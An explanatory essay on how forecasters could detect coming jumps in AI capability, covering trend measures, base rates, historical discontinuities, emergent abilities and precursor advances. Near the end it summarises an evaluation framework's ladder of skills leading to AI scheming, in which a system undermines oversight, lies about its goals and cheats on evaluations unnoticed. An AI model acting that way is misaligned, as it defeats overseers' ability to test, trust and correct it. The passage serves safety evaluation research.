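# Detecting approaching jumps in AI capability from earlier published advances

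## How AI advances become public, and what a warning would have to do

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive systems the same test and plotting the scores against time. A new system usually scores close to what the earlier results predict, but occasionally one scores far higher. A gain well beyond what the previous trend on a stated measure predicted for the date is called a capability jump. After a jump, people tend to look back over the preceding months and find papers and test results that seem to point to it. An earlier advance that did make the jump more likely is called a precursor. It is harder to say whether someone reading those papers before the jump could have recognised them as a warning.

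In the spring of 2026, AI hacking ability rose faster than its recent trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures this ability by the length of task a system can complete on its own, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. In April, two new systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, went well past even the steeper trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI could not say whether this was a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

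### Models, compute and reasoning

Both of those systems are language models. A developer makes one by running an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a layered mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights, and adjusting the weights until the network predicts text well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad store of information and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems.

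Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A model also uses compute every time it answers a question, and more if the developer lets it write at length before answering. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers.

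OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares it with GPT-4, released in March 2023, using figures from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can finish. GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a human programmer four minutes, while o1 could finish tasks that take 40 minutes.

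Kaplan's data show how little of that change came from pre-training. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The older GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal combined capability score, GPT-4o got 127 and o1 got 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than either, 0.876, and scored only 137. Someone tracking only pre-training would therefore have had no reason to expect o1.

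### Four kinds of published advance

The most familiar kind is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. Developers usually publish scores on the day they announce a model, and outside testers such as METR and AISI add their own results, sometimes later. Scores are often less exact than they look. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show its upper limit.

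Most benchmarks also reach their ceiling within years or even months of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and after that they can't measure further improvement. AISI had this problem with the April models, which solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite even though AISI capped how much text they could process on each one. Bengio and colleagues add that benchmarks can be contaminated, meaning that the training data includes the test questions and the model may have memorized the answers.

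The second kind of advance, a technique, becomes public in a paper. Authors commonly post it online as a preprint, a manuscript that anyone can read before journal referees have checked it, so the news spreads quickly. One published technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They also note that the public knows little about how developers build the most advanced models. Companies don't have to publish their methods, so they may have developed new techniques even in a year when few were published.

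An advance can also become public when a developer releases the model itself. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, and nobody can recall it afterwards. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. Anthropic did neither with Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying that it did not plan to make the model generally available but had given access to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, which was the first official notice to everyone else.

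The fourth kind is a solved open problem, which is an answer to a question nobody had answered before, such as a proof of a mathematical conjecture. It becomes public when someone posts the solution and others check it. A model can't have memorised the solution from an answer key, although a forgotten solution may occasionally exist in the literature. The gold-medal scores that Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached with reasoning models at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad don't belong here, because the people who set the problems knew the answers.

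Undiscovered faults in working software are a similar case. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic described that fault after the maintainers had fixed it. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that commits the company to the details without revealing them, so outsiders could know that Anthropic had a finding before they could know what it was.

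Outsiders see none of this until somebody decides to publish. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic. He writes that one could argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a one-time jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. That explanation no longer fit the data once METR included Anthropic's unreleased internal models.

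Sometimes the missing evidence comes out years later. The same month, OpenAI published a record of how well its successive models predict text. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. So nearly all of the company's progress in that period had come from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which would have been useful for a forecaster to know in 2024.

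People who draw up lists of signs to watch have run into the same limit. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a forum post written when OpenAI's o3 model was new, tries to work out how soon AI might replace people in nearly all economic activity. The post says the most important sign is probably how much AI is speeding up AI research, but that people outside the leading companies probably can't see this.

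### Three papers in six months

In an invented example, a forecaster is following a benchmark of 400 tasks in planning the synthesis of chemicals. The best score is 34% and has been rising by about six percentage points a year. In January, a university group posts a paper on a training technique that gets a model to check each step of its plan. In March, a company reports that a small model can solve nearly every problem in an easier, school-level version of the test. In June, a third group finds that a model's scores on a sample of the hard tasks keep rising as it uses more compute on each question.

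On 1 July a forecaster has to decide whether to warn that the best published score will rise by at least 25 points within a year. She has only the three papers and the past scores. The scores published by the following 30 June will show whether the rise happened.

| | The step comes within the year | No step comes within the year |
|---|---|---|
| **She warns** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **She stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

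The deadline and the size of the jump are part of the warning. If she warns and the score jumps fourteen months later, her warning was a false alarm. A rise of 15 points within the year would also make it a false alarm, because the rise is too small.

Lead time runs from the date when the evidence for a warning became public to the date of the jump. Suppose a forecaster warns on 1 July, as soon as the evidence is public, and the jump comes on 10 February. The lead time is a little over seven months. If she had waited until November, the lead time would have been the same, but she would have wasted four months of it. She could also have warned in March, after two papers, and gained three months, but with thinner evidence.

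Before she reads any of the papers, she should find out how often steps like this happen. Suppose she collects five years of scores for each of eight comparable benchmarks and finds a rise of 25 points or more in four of the forty yearly periods. The base rate is then one in ten. Weather forecasters use the same term for the observed relative frequency of an event, as in the Developmental Testbed Center's *High-Resolution Hurricane Test*. She can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how far three papers should move her from one in ten.

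The base rate also shows why counting correct answers is a poor way to judge her. A forecaster who never warned about anything would have been right in 36 of those forty periods, or 90% of the time, and would have missed every step. Meteorologists have long known about this problem. A guide from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research works through a made-up year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits (correct warnings), 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives (days with no warning and no rain). Those forecasts were right on 83% of days. But rain fell on only 105 days, a base rate of 29%, so someone who forecast "dry" every morning would have been right on 71% of days and no help to anyone who needed to know when it would rain.

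### What people would do with the time

A false alarm and a missed event are seldom equally harmful. The meteorologists' guide gives the example of airport fog, where forecasters may reasonably warn too often because an unexpected fog is so much worse than an unnecessary precaution. In AI policy the balance is less clear. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

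The American response to Mythos shows what happens when officials start preparing after the jump. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), Anthropic announced the model in April, and in early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models before release. Less than two weeks later the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins regard this as one of the easier cases. Organisations such as Mozilla could use a private version of the model to find and patch faults in their own software, and may have needed only a few weeks to do so. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines, pathogen surveillance and stocks of protective equipment, take far longer to put in place.

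Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND advise governments in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) to decide in advance which observable signs will make them revise their plans, such as AI taking over more than half of AI research. They also think that yearly assessments will be too slow if the largest changes arrive in the late 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report* team came to a similar view of its own annual report and began issuing updates between editions, as its members explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

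Developers need time to prepare safeguards. Before offering models as capable as Mythos Preview to the general public, Anthropic wanted systems that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less risky model. It also wrote that defending the world's computer infrastructure "might take years", while it expected AI to advance substantially within months. Researchers also need time to write and calibrate harder test tasks before models arrive that can solve all the old ones. Otherwise the tests will be too easy to show how large the next jump was.

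A warning that arrives with the jump gives no lead time, leaving only the delay before the new ability spreads. AISI measured that delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which found that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months as of October. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" but cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the April jumps.

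Defenders can't use all of those months, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a recent model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. The delay also exists only because a closed model had the capability first. If a jump first appears in a model that anyone can download, defenders and attackers get it on the same day.

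## What counts as a jump in capability

Whether a 25-point rise in one year is large depends on how quickly the score had been rising before. It would be only slightly above average on a benchmark that usually gains 20 points a year, but the forecaster's chemistry benchmark had been gaining six.

A common scale for such comparisons comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in the history of technology that the research group last revised substantially in 2020. Its researchers express a jump in time. They take the progress since the last data point, work out how many years the old trend would have needed to produce it, and subtract the years that actually passed:

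*jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (usual progress per year) − (years since the last value)*

On the chemistry benchmark, a rise of 25 points in one year equals a little over four years of progress at the usual rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of about 3.2 years. If the trend value is already known, the jump is the distance above it divided by the usual yearly rise. For example, a measure that normally rises two points a year and lands 20 points above its trend has jumped ten years.

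Many AI measures grow exponentially, and counting doublings shows how far ahead of the trend a new result is. METR originally estimated that the length of software task an AI system can finish had doubled every seven months since 2019. If a new model can finish tasks eight times as long as expected for its date, it is three doublings, or 21 months, ahead of that trend. In general, the size of the jump in time is the doubling time multiplied by log<sub>2</sub>(actual value ÷ expected value).

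When a trend is fast, even an enormous jump equals only a few years of progress. AI Impacts counted a jump as "substantial" only if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as "large" if it equaled at least a hundred. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, ten years is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. If the trend predicted a model that could do one-hour tasks, a substantial jump would require a model that could do tasks that take a person about seventy years of full-time work. An eightfold jump would fall far short of that threshold but would still upset most people's plans.

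A jump measured in years also shrinks as the trend speeds up. When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability from eight months to 4.7, an eightfold jump went from 24 months of progress to 14, even though the model's abilities were the same. So a forecaster should state her threshold in the measure's own units as well as in time. Time is still useful for planning, because a jump of 21 months means that a safeguard due in 21 months is needed now.

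### Jumps in older technologies

To find technologies that might have advanced abruptly, AI Impacts asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises (AI Impacts, 2019). It gathered about ninety suggestions and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a hundred.

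Many of these jumps came from sparse or noisy records, in which a new point can easily fall far from any line through the old ones. For each jump, a researcher therefore judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it. The group called jumps that passed this test "robust". Only ten events in the collection produced a robust jump worth more than a century of progress on the earlier trend.

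The first nuclear weapons are the most extreme modern case among the ten jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship.

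The Great Eastern also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the trend used to measure it. The ship was about 400 years ahead if one expects ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it is vertical. If that was the right curve to extend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

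The choice of measure can matter just as much. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. This was a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust jump. The researchers picked the trends because somebody thought they looked abrupt, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound on the base rate of such jumps. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet made important progress in 2012 but was only a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of competition results.

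Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read about each, and judged that 19 had advanced abruptly at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He considered the jump "big" in 12 of the 50, or 24%. He then guessed that about a third of those 12, or 4 of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and that a technology that has such a jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of having it in any given year.

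Sempere's sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but his judgements are less rigorous because they are one person's impressions, mostly from encyclopaedia articles. He also suspected that his interest in sudden change made him see too much of it. Neither figure can replace the forecaster's count of forty yearly periods on comparable benchmarks, because both concern whole technologies over decades or centuries, while she needs to know how often a particular kind of score rises by 25 points in twelve months.

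### Steps, accelerations and changes of measure

If a measure that has been rising two points a year gains 20 points at once and then returns to its old pace, it has taken a step. If its pace instead increases to four points a year, it has accelerated. A year after accelerating, it is only two points above the old trend, which could easily be noise, and it takes ten years to get 20 points above. No single result along the way is a jump, so someone watching only for jumps would never warn of the acceleration.

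Jumps and accelerations often come together. Grace found a sharp change of pace in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are an example. The highest temperature at which any known material did this had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic put the record 140 years ahead of the trend, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. If it holds, a forecaster who has just failed to predict a jump has reason to expect fast progress to follow.

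A trend line can also jump because people change what they measure. In the simplest case, a tester starts letting models use a calculator, and arithmetic scores suddenly rise even though the models are the same.

A jump can also appear on a graph because earlier progress did not qualify for it. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane made the first non-stop flight at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts scores this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. Planes had been getting gradually faster since 1903, but this progress did not show in the transatlantic record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first plane would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range.

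The first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump in the transatlantic speed record in 1957. Grace points out that people could plausibly have predicted it from the trend in rocket speeds, because a missile needs a certain minimum speed to cross an ocean, and rocket speeds were rising towards that minimum faster than plane speeds were.

### Whether AI progress has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: Epoch's own index of general capability, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time), an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write code. It fits eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

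A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so the researchers scored the curves on prediction. They fitted each curve to the results up to some date, measured its error on the next six months of results, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

On the first three measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards fit the data worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. Two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and climbed two to three times as fast, so there was both a step and an acceleration. Several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine the growth rate precisely.

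WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training for such conditions. The results also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too short to show a break. The three measures that did show acceleration lean heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes it easy to reward correct ones in training, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

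The two-line description depends on sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning, which nobody could do before the first reasoning models came out. It is good evidence that progress sped up, but it is little help in judging whether anyone could have predicted the speed-up from the curves alone.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks into a single score and estimates the date of the break from the data, without the sorting. The pace of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, some months before reasoning models appeared. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the doubling the paper set as its threshold. When the method was run on synthetic data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

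In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until an inflection point, then slows and levels off. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

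They also built a more elaborate version in which a model's ability is its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. In this version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that a series of such curves, each rising as the previous one flattens, looks roughly exponential until the series ends. If they are right, METR's steady trend is a series of separate breakthroughs and will last only as long as new ones arrive.

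The same 15 points can support both an exponential and a plateau because the two fits measure error differently. METR fits the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. The simple sigmoid minimises errors in the task lengths themselves, so the last few models almost entirely determine its shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their curves only against the data used to fit them, and that they wanted to offer a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

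The simple sigmoid soon conflicted with new data. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025, so time horizons should never exceed twice their level at that date. The best model in the data at that time was OpenAI's o3. A conversion formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives it a time horizon of a little under two hours, which would put the ceiling at about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the sigmoid paper, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a lower confidence bound of five hours.

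The two-part version is harder to dismiss because it stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and only then flattens. METR's November findings on Anthropic's unreleased models and the autumn's results in mathematics suggest that progress has not flattened since. Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough must have arrived, since they argued only that growth would stop without one. That makes their idea hard to refute and of limited use to forecasters, who would still have to work out when the next breakthrough is due. Bengio and colleagues, writing in the same month, considered a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible up to 2030.

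### Gradual progress across ordinary work

The measures so far mostly test mathematics and code. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied progress in ordinary jobs. The MIT group gave 41 language models more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 ratings of the responses from people with experience of the work. A response succeeded if a manager could use it without edits.

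In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was just over 70%. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. In METR's data, success falls about four times as steeply with task length.

On a steep curve, a modest improvement can take a range of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. On a shallow curve, the same improvement raises the success rate a little on every task, which they call a rising tide. They found mostly rising tides and concluded that AI is unlikely to overtake people across large groups of tasks from one year to the next.

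The slope also affects how fast progress seems. In the MIT data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the success rate itself rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both can be true because the curve is nearly flat, so a small lift moves the point where it crosses 60% a long way towards longer tasks. If the curve were four times as steep, like METR's, the same lift would give a doubling time of about 11 months. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to state progress as the yearly change in success rate. Converting task lengths into years of progress requires knowing the slope.

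They looked for errors that might explain the gap with METR. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changed its slope, and the workers' time estimates would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. They think it is more likely due to the kind of task. Many of METR's tasks have a definite right answer, such as finding a particular bug, whereas there are many acceptable ways to write a report.

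The study included only tasks that fit into a single prompt, needed an answer of at most 700 words, and required no files or software. Its ratings also stop in 2025, before the jump in hacking capability the following spring. Even if the ratings had continued, an average over thousands of office tasks could have stayed smooth through that jump.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

The dispute over what counts as a jump began with "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They compared models by size and training compute, not by release date. For instance, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on three-digit addition, while the 13-billion-weight version did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that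 nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of small models.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring was responsible. Suppose five models, released a year apart, must each produce a ten-digit answer and get credit only if every digit is right. If mistakes on different digits are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power.

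| Model | Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.1% |
| Second | 60% | 0.6% |
| Third | 70% | 2.8% |
| Fourth | 80% | 10.7% |
| Fifth | 90% | 34.9% |

The fifth model is exactly on trend when answers are scored digit by digit. But when only complete answers are scored, the first four models gained about 3.5 points a year and the fifth gained 24 points, which is a jump of nearly six years by AI Impacts' formula.

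Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden rises became gradual. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict rule. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

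Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a lack of partial credit couldn't be the full explanation because sudden rises also occurred on multiple-choice questions. But multiple-choice scoring can also produce sudden rises, because a model gets no credit when it ranks the right answer second and full credit once that answer ranks first. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored one family of Google models by the probability they gave to the right option, the jumps on those questions disappeared too.

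*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which requires only a hidden score that improves smoothly and a threshold for success. The benchmark measures how often the hidden score clears the threshold, and that share can rise sharply while the score itself improves only gradually.

The jump still matters. A ten-digit sum with nine correct digits is wrong, and for many purposes people care about the strict score. The argument is useful to a forecaster because it gives her a smoother measure to watch, though that may not be enough to predict the jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that small models were getting better at predicting the correct answer well before their accuracy rose, but they couldn't tell from this at what model size accuracy would rise sharply.

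The dispute has shifted since 2025, because researchers have found sudden changes that remain under smooth scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting weights, and tested the networks on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many network sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for networks that had learned a general method and one for networks that had not, with few results in between.

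The share of networks that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size. But developers normally train one model at each size, so if a small model falls in the failing cluster and the next larger one falls in the successful cluster, the graph shows a jump. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous one. They also found two clusters when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions.

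Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs of each. Using copies saved throughout training, they tracked the probability that a model gave to the correct next word or symbol, a measure that has no pass mark. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The rise came at a different moment in every run, and earlier on average in larger models.

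The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier parts of a text it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the new attention patterns into the copy saved just before the rise, most of the ability appeared there too. So something inside these models had changed abruptly. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), as of November 2026 scoring explained some of the reported cases but not all, and researchers still couldn't say in general which sudden improvements reflect a real change in a model's workings.

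These models were tiny (Baherwani's largest had 410 million weights), and the skills were mostly single and simple. A benchmark combines many skills, so its score changes more smoothly. If each of the 400 chemistry tasks switched abruptly from failure to success at its own random time, the overall score would still climb steadily, by about 24 tasks a year at the old pace. For the score to rise 25 points in a year, 100 tasks have to switch in that year. Luck on individual tasks won't produce that, so the tasks would need something in common, such as a training technique that helps with all of them at once.

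## What makes an earlier advance a precursor, and how precursors are found

Researchers may publish the technique behind a jump in capability before anyone builds the system that achieves the jump. The forecaster's January paper, on getting a model to check each step of its plan, could describe such a technique, or it could be one of the many papers whose methods never raise scores much on a hard benchmark.

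An advance is a precursor only in relation to a stated jump. If A is the advance and J is the jump, A is a precursor of J when J is more likely with A than without it:

*P(J given A) > P(J without A)*

A paper can be a precursor to one jump but not to another. The January technique, for example, might raise the chance of a jump in planning syntheses but not in translation. Whether a paper counts also depends on the deadline, because a technique that takes three years to reach working systems hardly changes the chance of a jump in the next twelve months.

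The inequality does not show why J is more likely. The advance might help cause the jump, it might demonstrate the same ability early, or the advance and the jump might both result from something else, such as a large purchase of chips.

### Causes, early showings and shared causes

An enabling advance is part of the cause of the jump, which means that the jump would not have come by the same date without it. If the system that makes the chemistry jump turns out not to check its steps, the January paper was not an enabling advance, however well its subject seems to fit. Developers can sometimes test this by training the system again without the technique, which is called an ablation. The forecaster can't do this on 1 July because the jump hasn't happened yet, so she has to judge whether the technique removes the obstacle that holds current models back and whether developers can afford to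 use it on a large model.

A leading result doesn't cause the later jump. The jump on the hard tasks would still come if the company in March had never tried its small model on the school-level problems. The result is evidence of a coming jump only if the hard tasks require the same ability. She can check this by seeing whether, among existing models of similar size, those that do best on the school-level problems also do best on the hard ones. If they don't, the small model may just have learned textbook answers.

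A sign can also share a cause with the jump. Suppose developers buy far more compute, and translation scores rise in spring and chemistry scores in autumn. The two improvements tend to occur together because they share a cause, though better translation neither causes better chemistry nor is an early form of it. A forecaster can test for this by checking whether the sign still improves the forecast once the cause is known.

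Suppose that in 400 yearly periods, developers greatly increased compute in 100, and a chemistry jump followed in 30 of those. Only 10 jumps occurred in the other 300 periods, so the base rate is 10%. Translation scores rose sharply in 80 of the 100 periods with extra compute and in 60 of the other 300, and had no other connection with chemistry. Of the 140 periods with a sharp rise in translation scores, 26 would then also have a chemistry jump, or 19%. Someone who doesn't know whether compute increased should raise their estimate from 10% to 19% after seeing such a rise. But if they know that developers greatly increased compute, they should put the chance of a jump at 30%, whether or not translation scores rose sharply.

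The forecaster's June paper, which shows that scores rise with the compute used per question, is harder to classify. It is a leading result because it demonstrates the ability on the tasks she is following. It also becomes an enabling advance if developers read it and decide to use more compute on each question.

### A hard case: o1 and the hacking jump

Real advances are often like the June paper. OpenAI's o1, the company's first reasoning model, came out sixteen months before the April 2026 jump in hacking ability. It is a plausible precursor in all three ways.

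Whether o1 enabled the jump depends on whether "o1" means the technique of training models to reason at length or OpenAI's release of a model trained that way. If nobody had ever used the technique, the jump would almost certainly not have come in April 2026, since so much of the progress after GPT-4 depended on reasoning. If only OpenAI's release had been missing, another developer might soon have released a similar model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had launched R1, which reportedly performed about as well as o1. But DeepSeek could have been following OpenAI, which had previewed o1 in September 2024. So the technique easily passes the test, while the release may only have brought the jump forward by some months.

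The o1 model is a less convincing precursor. It could finish much longer software tasks than GPT-4, and finding faults in software draws on many of the same skills, but those weren't hacking tasks. Success on easier hacking tasks would be a closer match. AISI had been recording those results all along, but the April jump still exceeded their trend.

The scores also shared a cause with the jump. Developers were shifting effort from pre-training to post-training and to longer answers, which would help with hacking, mathematics and much else. A sign like this is most useful when the cause is hidden. Someone inside OpenAI who knew about the shift would have learned little more from o1's published scores. Outsiders had no figures on it until late 2026, so the scores were some of their best evidence that anything had changed.

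None of this would have given a forecaster in December 2024 reason to expect a jump in hacking in particular, or to expect it in April 2026. Reasoning was probably necessary for that jump, but a necessary condition can be met long before an event, or without the event ever happening.

### Skills that a later ability cannot do without

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has built a warning scheme around "precursory capabilities". Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define these as simpler skills that a later action requires. They took the idea from event trees, the branching diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold.

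Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be a locksmith, which requires skill with tools and good hand-eye coordination. Before that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. They arrange such skills in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without safeguards.

They sketch one of these ladders for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. At the bottom, the system can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further up, it can reason that people have power over it, and then that it needs to undermine their oversight. Later, it can lie about its goals and capabilities. At the top, it can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing. The order is meant to be causal, so a system can't see a need to undermine oversight before it can reason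 that people have power over it.

How much warning a necessary skill gives depends on how rare it is. If J can't happen without A, then:

*P(J given A) = P(J) ÷ P(A)*

Suppose that one of the 10,000 adults in a town is going to rob the vault, which requires both good enough hand-eye coordination and the ability to pick the lock. If 9,900 of them have the coordination, learning that a particular person has it raises the chance that they are the robber from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,900. If only 20 of them can pick the lock, learning that someone can do so raises the chance to 1 in 20, so only the lock-picking skill is a useful warning.

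The same formula applies to the chemistry benchmark. Suppose the forecaster is sure that no jump can come without a technique like the one in the January paper. Finding that technique should raise her forecast from 10% to 50% if she had given such a technique a 20% chance of appearing that year, but only to 11% if she had given it a 90% chance.

A missing skill can be more informative, because it rules the jump out. Developers already used simpler skills in roughly this way. Pistillo and Stix write that Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to attest in a report that a model was still far enough from each dangerous threshold. They say the company tested for simpler abilities that would come before full autonomy.

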